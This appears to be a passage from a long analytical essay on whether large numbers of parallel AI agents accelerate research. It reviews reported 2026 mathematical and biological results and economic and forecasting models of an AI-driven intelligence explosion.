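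OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed their user data to solve the problem. The company says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Bubeck told reporters that the agents had solved the Euler problem by a completely different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but that their Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one.

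The similarity doesn't settle the matter. Both groups could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, just as Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus. But even by OpenAI's account, the two efforts were not fully independent, because OpenAI started its run after hearing a rumour about the other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "We were curious if ours could do it too" in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

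The rumour was also wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a Millennium Problem. Willison wonders whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now lead a company to spend millions of dollars to get there first. If so, AI could make multiples more common. Rivals normally don't repeat a discovery once they hear it is finished, but from a rumour they learn that a problem is solvable without learning how.

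### Many problems with one prompt each

OpenAI used its agents very differently for its next large release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

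This kind of parallel work involves very little duplication, because every problem is different. We can't tell from the total how much repeated attempts would have added. If each attempt at any problem had the same 9% chance of success, ten attempts at each would have produced results on about 62% of the problems. But if the 372 were the only problems the model could get results on, nine more attempts at each would have added almost nothing.

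Results also have to reach other researchers before a community can accumulate them. Huiberts (2026) complains in *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, that OpenAI spread its 372 results over 719 files and failed to credit the sources of ideas. The release was still of some use, since Alpöge's timeline for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis starts with a result that OpenAI announced on the same day.

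Two other results came from little more than one model and a few people. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For example, breaking a key with 128 bits of strength would take about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

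The cost works out to nearly $1,700 an hour, so many copies of the model were probably running at once. That makes it harder for an insight theorist to argue that one very able researcher succeeded where a whole community had failed.

The second result was a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The problem had been open for decades. As Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas. They checked, simplified and clarified the work.

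### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the points where a particular function equals zero. It limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026.

Alpöge chose the direction, according to his own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he found a suitable setting for the full problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the decisive step. An older method had proved a similar hypothesis for certain curves by using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole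 numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude suggested imitating this property with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

The timeline runs for 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge has not said how many copies of Claude took part, but there must have been many. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. If Claude wrote them all between 6 October and the release, it averaged more than four lines a second. Most of the copies may have been filling in details, in which case the main ideas could have come from a few conversations.

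Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. That supports the view that discoveries come from individual insight. But a mathematician quoted in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says the proof also draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of it. In Jones's model of the burden of knowledge, a person in his position would need many specialist partners, and Claude seems to have taken their place.

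In an earlier attempt, in August, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found an unexpected related result. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* traces a key step to one subagent, an agent working for a coordinating agent. The subagent received its task at 21:29. At 23:48, after about 37 minutes with almost no output, it wrote out the whole argument at once. It then listed ways the argument might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new", and the coordinating agent's first reaction was "my prior is that it's wrong."

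This looks very much like individual insight, although every copy had the same ability. A group can also easily lose a good idea. More agents would not have helped if the coordinator had acted on its first reaction instead of sending the argument for review.

### Runs with a clear division of labour

Parallel work is easier to organize when someone already knows how to solve the problem. Also in August, Anthropic had Claude agents write a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents worked in parallel for eleven days, writing intermediate statements, checking each other's statements and proving them. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. The agents could divide up the work because mathematicians had already published a proof.

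On 2 December, Google DeepMind's agents proved a previously unproven case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of agents, which ran on an internal version of Gemini 4.

The clearest example of divided labour comes from biology. OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research had 1,946 agents connect the results of gene-disruption experiments in mouse brains with the scientific literature. The agents finished in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). The researchers estimated, using assumed rather than measured reading times, that one person would need months to a year.

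Unlike the other runs, this one included a comparison with a single agent. Experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote each. They preferred the group's report in 45 of 60 judgements and the single agent's in 10, with five ties. In the largest task, the group cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11.

The group therefore read much more, and the comparison can't show whether a single agent would have done as well if it had read as much. The experts also judged which interpretation they preferred, not whether it was true. One of the group's leads links the gene Dctn1 to cholesterol production and possibly to neurodegeneration, but only a laboratory test can show whether it is right.

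### The runs compared

| Run | Agents | Time | Model | Human guidance | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 100 on Euler, then about 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | New OpenAI model, updated mid-run | Staff chose problems, moved agents and pooled insights | Easy: Lean |
| October release | Mostly one prompt per problem | Unclear | Unreleased OpenAI model | Very little | Mixed: only some papers had Lean code |
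| HAWK attack | Probably many copies | 60 hours | Claude Mythos Preview | One researcher | Fairly easy: experts can follow the attack |
| Spanning trees | Unclear | Unclear | GPT-6.2 Astra | Three authors checked and simplified | Moderate: experts read the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Probably many copies | 41 days | Claude | One mathematician chose the direction | Easy: Lean |
| Cohen–Lenstra case | A team | Unclear | Internal version of Gemini 4 | One mathematician guided the team | Easy: computer-checked main theorems |
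| Mouse-brain data | 1,946 | 32 minutes | GPT-Rosalind | Researchers supplied the data | Hard: needs laboratory tests |

The number of agents had no obvious relationship to the importance of the result. But the model, the problem and the guidance differed in nearly every case, so we can't use the table to estimate what more agents would have added. All the mathematical successes used capable models, and OpenAI cites a "step change" in its new model's performance as one reason it tried the Millennium Problems. That fits the insight model's emphasis on better researchers, although nobody has reported what 10,000 copies of an older model would have achieved.

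### Why mathematics may flatter parallel search

A company can run any number of agents on a theorem and keep whichever proof a computer accepts. Even the enormous Riemann proof took little time to check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, by which time dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had accepted the proof. An AI company has no equivalent test for whether a new training method will still work in a model a hundred times larger.

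Checking proofs in Lean also has limits. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still correct, but readers can't rely on the written proof to explain why.

Mathematicians also don't need to wait for experiments. A three-month training run for an AI model takes about 25 times as long as OpenAI's agents spent on Navier–Stokes. Without more chips, extra agents can plan experiments more carefully but can't get results much faster. The mouse-brain agents have already reached a similar limit. They produced their leads in half an hour, but the laboratory tests will take much longer.

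Prize problems also come with an exact question that experts already consider important. AI researchers have to choose their own questions, and in controlled tests, many of the questions agents chose were minor.

In other ways, AI research is the easier field. A company can use a training method that saves 5% of its computing power and then look for another, whereas a proof with a gap in it may be worthless. A company can also use a method straight away without knowing why it works, but mathematicians want more from a proof than a correct result. On 3 September, two days before OpenAI's agents finished, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

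The gains from large groups of agents will therefore probably vary a lot within AI research. Making code run faster is much like proving a theorem, because a short test shows whether a change worked, so thousands of agents could try different changes at once. The search for a successor to the transformer is much less like proving a theorem, because a short test may not reveal a new design's advantage.

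## Growth estimates and forecasting models: how much is a larger research force worth?

Nobody has rerun OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort with a hundredth of the agents, so forecasters who want to know what a larger research force is worth mostly borrow from economics. Economists have long compared the number of researchers in a field with how fast the field advances. Their usual equation, which goes back to a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, combines effective effort, N^λ, with a penalty for ideas that have become harder to find:

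growth rate of knowledge = δ × N^λ / A^β

Here A is the field's stock of knowledge (for AI, the quality of its software), δ is a constant, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a field with four times as much knowledge needs twice the effective effort to keep growing at the same rate.

### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues measured this for several industries, including computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the start.

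The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over those years, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings in the number of transistors, so this record doesn't show that extra researchers achieve little.

When a field grows at a steady rate, N^λ must grow at the same rate as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of N. This ratio, which Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls r, is about 5 for chips.

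Steady growth makes r easy to calculate but doesn't determine λ. The chip figures fit λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1 equally well. Suppose the industry had suddenly hired 100 times as many equally good researchers. Progress would at first have been 100 times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5. Both versions eventually reach the same number of transistors, because r is the same, but the one with the larger λ does so sooner. Tadepalli (2026) makes the same point about AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, where the data determine λ only in combination with the other parameters.

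To separate λ from β, we'd need a field whose workforce jumped while its problems stayed equally hard. American mathematics came close when Soviet mathematicians arrived after the Soviet collapse, but jobs and journal pages were scarce, so we can't tell how much the newcomers might otherwise have added.

### Estimates for AI research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns to research in three areas of AI, measuring effort by the number of people who published papers in each. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken literally, this λ means that ten times as many researchers supply 25 times the effective effort, as if colleagues made each other more productive and never repeated each other's work. More likely, computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and the estimate of λ includes the effects of both.

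The estimates of the ratio r are less strange. Ho and Whitfill's central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% range lies entirely above 1 only for language models. Tadepalli collects other estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess.

The value 1 matters once AI does all the research. Better software then supplies more or better researchers, so N rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of software quality becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from such estimates that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

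Chan and colleagues calculate how fast this would go, starting with software that doubles in training efficiency every 4.5 months. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

That date depends on λ as well as r. With λ = 0.5 and the same r, β is 0.36 and each doubling takes about 91% as long as the last. Progress then takes more than three and a half years to become ten times as fast. A forecaster with the right r but the wrong λ can correctly predict an explosion but get its timing wrong by years.

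Estimates of r are also uncertain. They are probably too high for a company with a fixed number of chips, because some past software gains depended on growing computing power. They could be too low because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Chan and colleagues also suggest that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius. If so, improving the researchers would be worth more than the equation implies.

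### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that AI already does all the research. They ask whether AI progress could speed up with no growth in human staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

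The return to research is again r, but the inputs now include both people and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 on this index. The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

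One estimate of how close AI companies are compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work, while Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

Both figures could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and if the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4%. But if the return to research were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the reported gain would already exceed it. The two estimates of the return use slightly different inputs, so this comparison is rough. The gain per point also seems to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5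 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### How many weak researchers equal one strong one?

In these equations, Merton's question about the worth of a genius becomes how many copies of a weaker model one copy of a better model is worth. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI labour as the number of copies multiplied by e^(γ × index score), with γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so one extra point on the index is worth 16 to 35% more copies. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Merton's figure of 30 scientists to match Kelvin happens to fall within that range.

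The estimate of γ is weak because it combines two older studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. The formula also assumes that some number of weaker copies can always match a stronger one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for AI research. The assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

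Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks that can't fully replace one another. AI capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given number of chips can do on them. More copies help only with tasks that AI can do. Everything else waits for people, so even an unlimited number of copies can't raise research capacity beyond

human capacity × (1 − share automated)^(−1/(1 − σ))

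where σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, unlimited copies that could do half the tasks would multiply research capacity by at most 5.9. If they could do 90%, the limit would be about 370. If tasks couldn't replace each other at all (σ = 0), the two limits would be only 2 and 10. Benjamin Jones, whose burden-of-knowledge model came up earlier, uses similar ingredients in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*: the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

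In this model, an intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, which means each must have a return above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain.

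Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. This appears to favour the accumulation model, because efficiency determines how many copies a company can run, but the result probably understates how much of an obstacle research taste is. Tadepalli infers which tasks AI can do from how long they take people, and an AI system that can finish a month of programming may still be bad at deciding which program to write, however long that decision takes.

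Even steady gains can stop if agents improve only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues imagine two necessary processes, where the total compute needed is the sum of what each uses. If both use the same amount and agents reduce one to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check.

### Coding labour and research taste in the AI Futures Model

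The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), treats coding and research taste separately, so it can represent both accounts of discovery. In the model, automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, while better taste lets it choose better directions and learn more from each experiment.

More coding agents run into two kinds of diminishing returns. The model first applies a λ of about 0.5 to coding labour. It then combines this labour with the computing power available for experiments:

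experiments completed = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C and L are computing power and coding labour after discounts for diminishing returns, a is the weight on computing power, and ρ is about −0.155. A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. Suppose that a is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1. A hundred times as many coding agents then multiply the number of experiments by only 2.9, and unlimited agents multiply it by nearly 90. The real limit could be far from that, since the developers' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to about 200 times.

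The model multiplies completed experiments by taste to get research effort, so doubling taste doubles effort, with no such discount. To double effort by adding coding agents instead, the company in the example would need about 19 times as many.

This gives taste a large role, as the insight model would. But the forecasting model treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste, which is closer to the accumulation model. If 999 researchers have a taste of 1 and the thousandth has a taste of 3.7, the average is 1.003, so hiring that person hardly matters. If that person chose everybody's experiments, the company's taste would be nearer 3.7. The developers accept that the average is a simplification. The simplification matters less once AI systems have better taste than everybody on the staff, because every copy then has the same taste.

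The fastest scenarios in the model come from a "taste-only singularity", in which each improvement in taste leads to the next one sooner, even without more chips or better coding. This occurred in 38% of simulations with Eli Lifland's settings in the original version, and in 51% with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026.

The project has since brought its forecasts forward. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. That estimate helps predict when automated researchers will arrive, but because it measures the overall speed-up, it doesn't separate the effect of more copies from the effect of better ones.

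### A hundred times as many copies

The table shows how much 100 times as many copies would add to effective research effort if computing power for experiments did not limit research. The last two columns show the effect of also doubling the copies' research taste, in two different ways.

| λ | 100 times as many copies | With doubled taste as a separate multiplier | With doubled taste counted as twice as many researchers |
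|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ×2.5 | ×5.0 | ×2.9 |
| 0.5 | ×10 | ×20 | ×14 |
| 0.8 | ×40 | ×80 | ×69 |

An insight theorist would use the third column, as the AI Futures Model does, because better judgement improves every experiment without duplicating work. Converting ability into an equivalent number of researchers, as Chan and colleagues do, leads to the last column, and the equation then discounts talent as heavily as headcount.

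If taste is a separate multiplier, doubling it raises research output as much as running 32 times as many copies when λ is 0.2, four times as many when λ is 0.5, and 2.4 times as many when λ is 0.8. Disagreements about the value of a great researcher may therefore come from different assumptions about how sharply returns diminish as more copies work in parallel.

A real company could expand its research workforce well over a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In METR's *RE-Bench* tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which suggests a workforce of about 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. If the company had 5,000 human researchers, 20 million would be a 4,000-fold increase, which would multiply effective research effort by about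 5 at λ = 0.2 and about 760 at λ = 0.8.

No field has ever grown 4,000-fold in one step. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these equations against growth of a few percent a year. In the simple models described earlier, λ fell as the workforce grew, so using a single value of λ for such a large increase probably exaggerates the gain.

### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine three companies that use the same total computing power but differ in the number, speed and quality of their staff.

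| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at a leading AI company | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. To them, chips seem to run 50 times more slowly, which is why the table lists fewer chips for AutomatedCorp.

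Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, because 800 people can't learn much from their experiments in a week, even with 500 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who believes this should also expect AutomatedCorp to achieve far more than NormalCorp. Someone who thinks only chips matter would have to expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as the others.

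The comparison is a good answer to people who think extra labour is worthless without extra chips. But cutting and adding researchers may not have symmetrical effects. Existing companies have presumably hired until another researcher added little, so losing most of their staff would hurt more than a similar expansion would help. AutomatedCorp also has only one chip per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp.

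The thought experiment changes the number, speed and talent of the staff together, so it doesn't show what numbers alone would add. Someone who favours individual insight could credit AutomatedCorp's whole advantage to speed and talent. Suppose its 200,000 researchers formed 1,000 groups of 200. If every group found the same 20 insights, λ would be zero. If each group instead found 20 insights at random from a pool of 20,000, together they would find about 12,600 different ones, and λ would be about 0.93. The thought experiment gives no reason to favour either outcome.

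### Trammell's ceiling

All these calculations assume that a company always gains something by adding researchers. Trammell rejects this because of the parallelization ceiling described earlier. In his model, effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide, coordinate and combine their work. His example of such technology is Anthropic's system for running teams of agents.

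He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, we can learn very little about the ceiling from historical estimates of r, because fields rarely reached it. Automation could change this by increasing the number of researchers much faster than people learn to organize them.

What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, and the averages from Chan and colleagues (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) can illustrate them. Suppose the ceiling is already the tighter limit and the number of AI researchers doubles whenever software quality doubles.

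| How fast the ceiling rises | Example: rise per doubling of software quality | Result | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as the number of researchers | 100% | Full acceleration | 76% |
| More slowly, but fast enough to outpace rising difficulty | 80% | Slower acceleration | 88% |
| Just fast enough to offset rising difficulty | 65% | Steady exponential growth | 100% |

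If the ceiling rose even more slowly, growth would slow down. So an r above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion, although an r below 1 is enough to rule one out in this model.

Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. New copies need no time to learn about a project, and they can all read each other's code and experiment logs. They are also unlikely to leave and start a competitor.

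The drawback of identical copies is that they think too much alike. Training them differently would help, but would make them somewhat harder to coordinate. The best balance may vary by task, since identical copies seem well suited to carrying out a plan and varied ones to looking for a new direction.

Trammell suggests running his proposed test of larger and larger groups of agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. A long project slows down both because the agents get in each other's way and because the remaining improvements get harder to find. Giving groups of different sizes the same amount of time helps to separate these two causes, which historical data can't do. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether the ceiling moves.

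He also suggests checking whether past NanoGPT improvements work independently of one another. If most do, different groups could have found them at the same time, but if they work only in combination, people probably had to find them in order.

Both tests would be cheap for an AI company to run. But NanoGPT is a small, well-studied problem with an exact score, so its ceiling may be a poor guide to open-ended research on frontier models.

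### Speed or ability?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, an October 2026 article on the economics blog Noahpinion, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that adding agents increases speed more than ability. If he is right, a million copies of a system would mostly reach the same results as one copy, only sooner.

Some of the controlled tests fit this claim. The three AgentRxiv laboratories reached an early target in about a third of the time one laboratory needed, but their final score was only slightly higher. The GitSwarm results fit it less well, since agents that built on a shared record scored well above a single agent repeatedly told to continue. The difference between speed and ability also matters less when the delay is long enough. If one agent would need a thousand years to prove a theorem and a thousand agents can prove it in a year, the group has done something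 the single agent never would have done in practice.

A common reply to this kind of argument is that the underlying models keep improving. The best evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI systems choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks and recruited 24 experts from leading companies and universities, at least two for each task. Each expert or AI system described experiments for a separate coding agent to run, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

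Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much chip time a model saved. If a model took 20 hours to reach the final score an expert reached in 40, it was counted as having twice the expert's taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times as high as the best expert attempts (95% range: 1.2 to 4.4). The leading score had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

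When they ignored chip time and compared only the final results, the scores doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no such acceleration. The newest models therefore seem to be improving mainly at reaching good results early, another example of the gap between speed and ability.

The models also had few original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. But it found none among the human experts' submissions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent and test something new. The test also leaves out choosing problems, which is an important part of research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they would score the work, two models' taste scores fell by about half, though with only four tasks this could have been chance.

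If the trend continued and applied to all of research taste, the chance of a taste-only singularity under Kokotajlo's settings would rise from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations.

They also applied the trend to Cunningham and colleagues' condition. In a fully automated laboratory, progress would sustain itself if γ, the exchange rate between quality and numbers, were above about 0.21, which is within the estimated range of 0.15 to 0.3. If a third of the research budget still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments, progress would not sustain itself for any γ in that range.

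Rapid improvement in the models counters the claim that a large AI workforce will never be much abler than today's. It doesn't answer Naam's point about numbers, because the gains come from better copies rather than more of them. But numbers and ability are connected if the agents build the better models, because faster work then produces abler models sooner. A company whose agents finish next year's model in four months gains that model's ability eight months early.

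### Where the chips run out

Agents and experiments compete for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents use 1% of a company's research chips, running 100 times as many would leave none for experiments. To keep running experiments, the company would have to buy more chips or make each agent use less computing power.

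How much this matters depends on how large experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments can miss ideas whose benefits appear only at large scale, but researchers can already predict some results for large models from small ones, and AI researchers may get better at it. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used company data to estimate whether extra labour can make up for missing computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

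Computing power can also limit the value of ideas that agents have already found. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. If a million agents raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, capability is still 100, so the better algorithms don't help until the company has more chips.

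Better research taste eases a shortage of chips because a company gets more from each experiment, whereas more copies of an AI researcher only lengthen the queue of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that even extra chips are not quite the same as better taste. A larger cluster lets researchers run more experiments in each round, but a longer project or a more efficient researcher gets through more rounds of learning from results.

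Agents can also think while they wait for experiments to finish. In one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began predicting results and deciding beforehand when to abandon an experiment. Its taste score rose by about 38% for a 53% increase in total cost, although the uncertainty range included no improvement.
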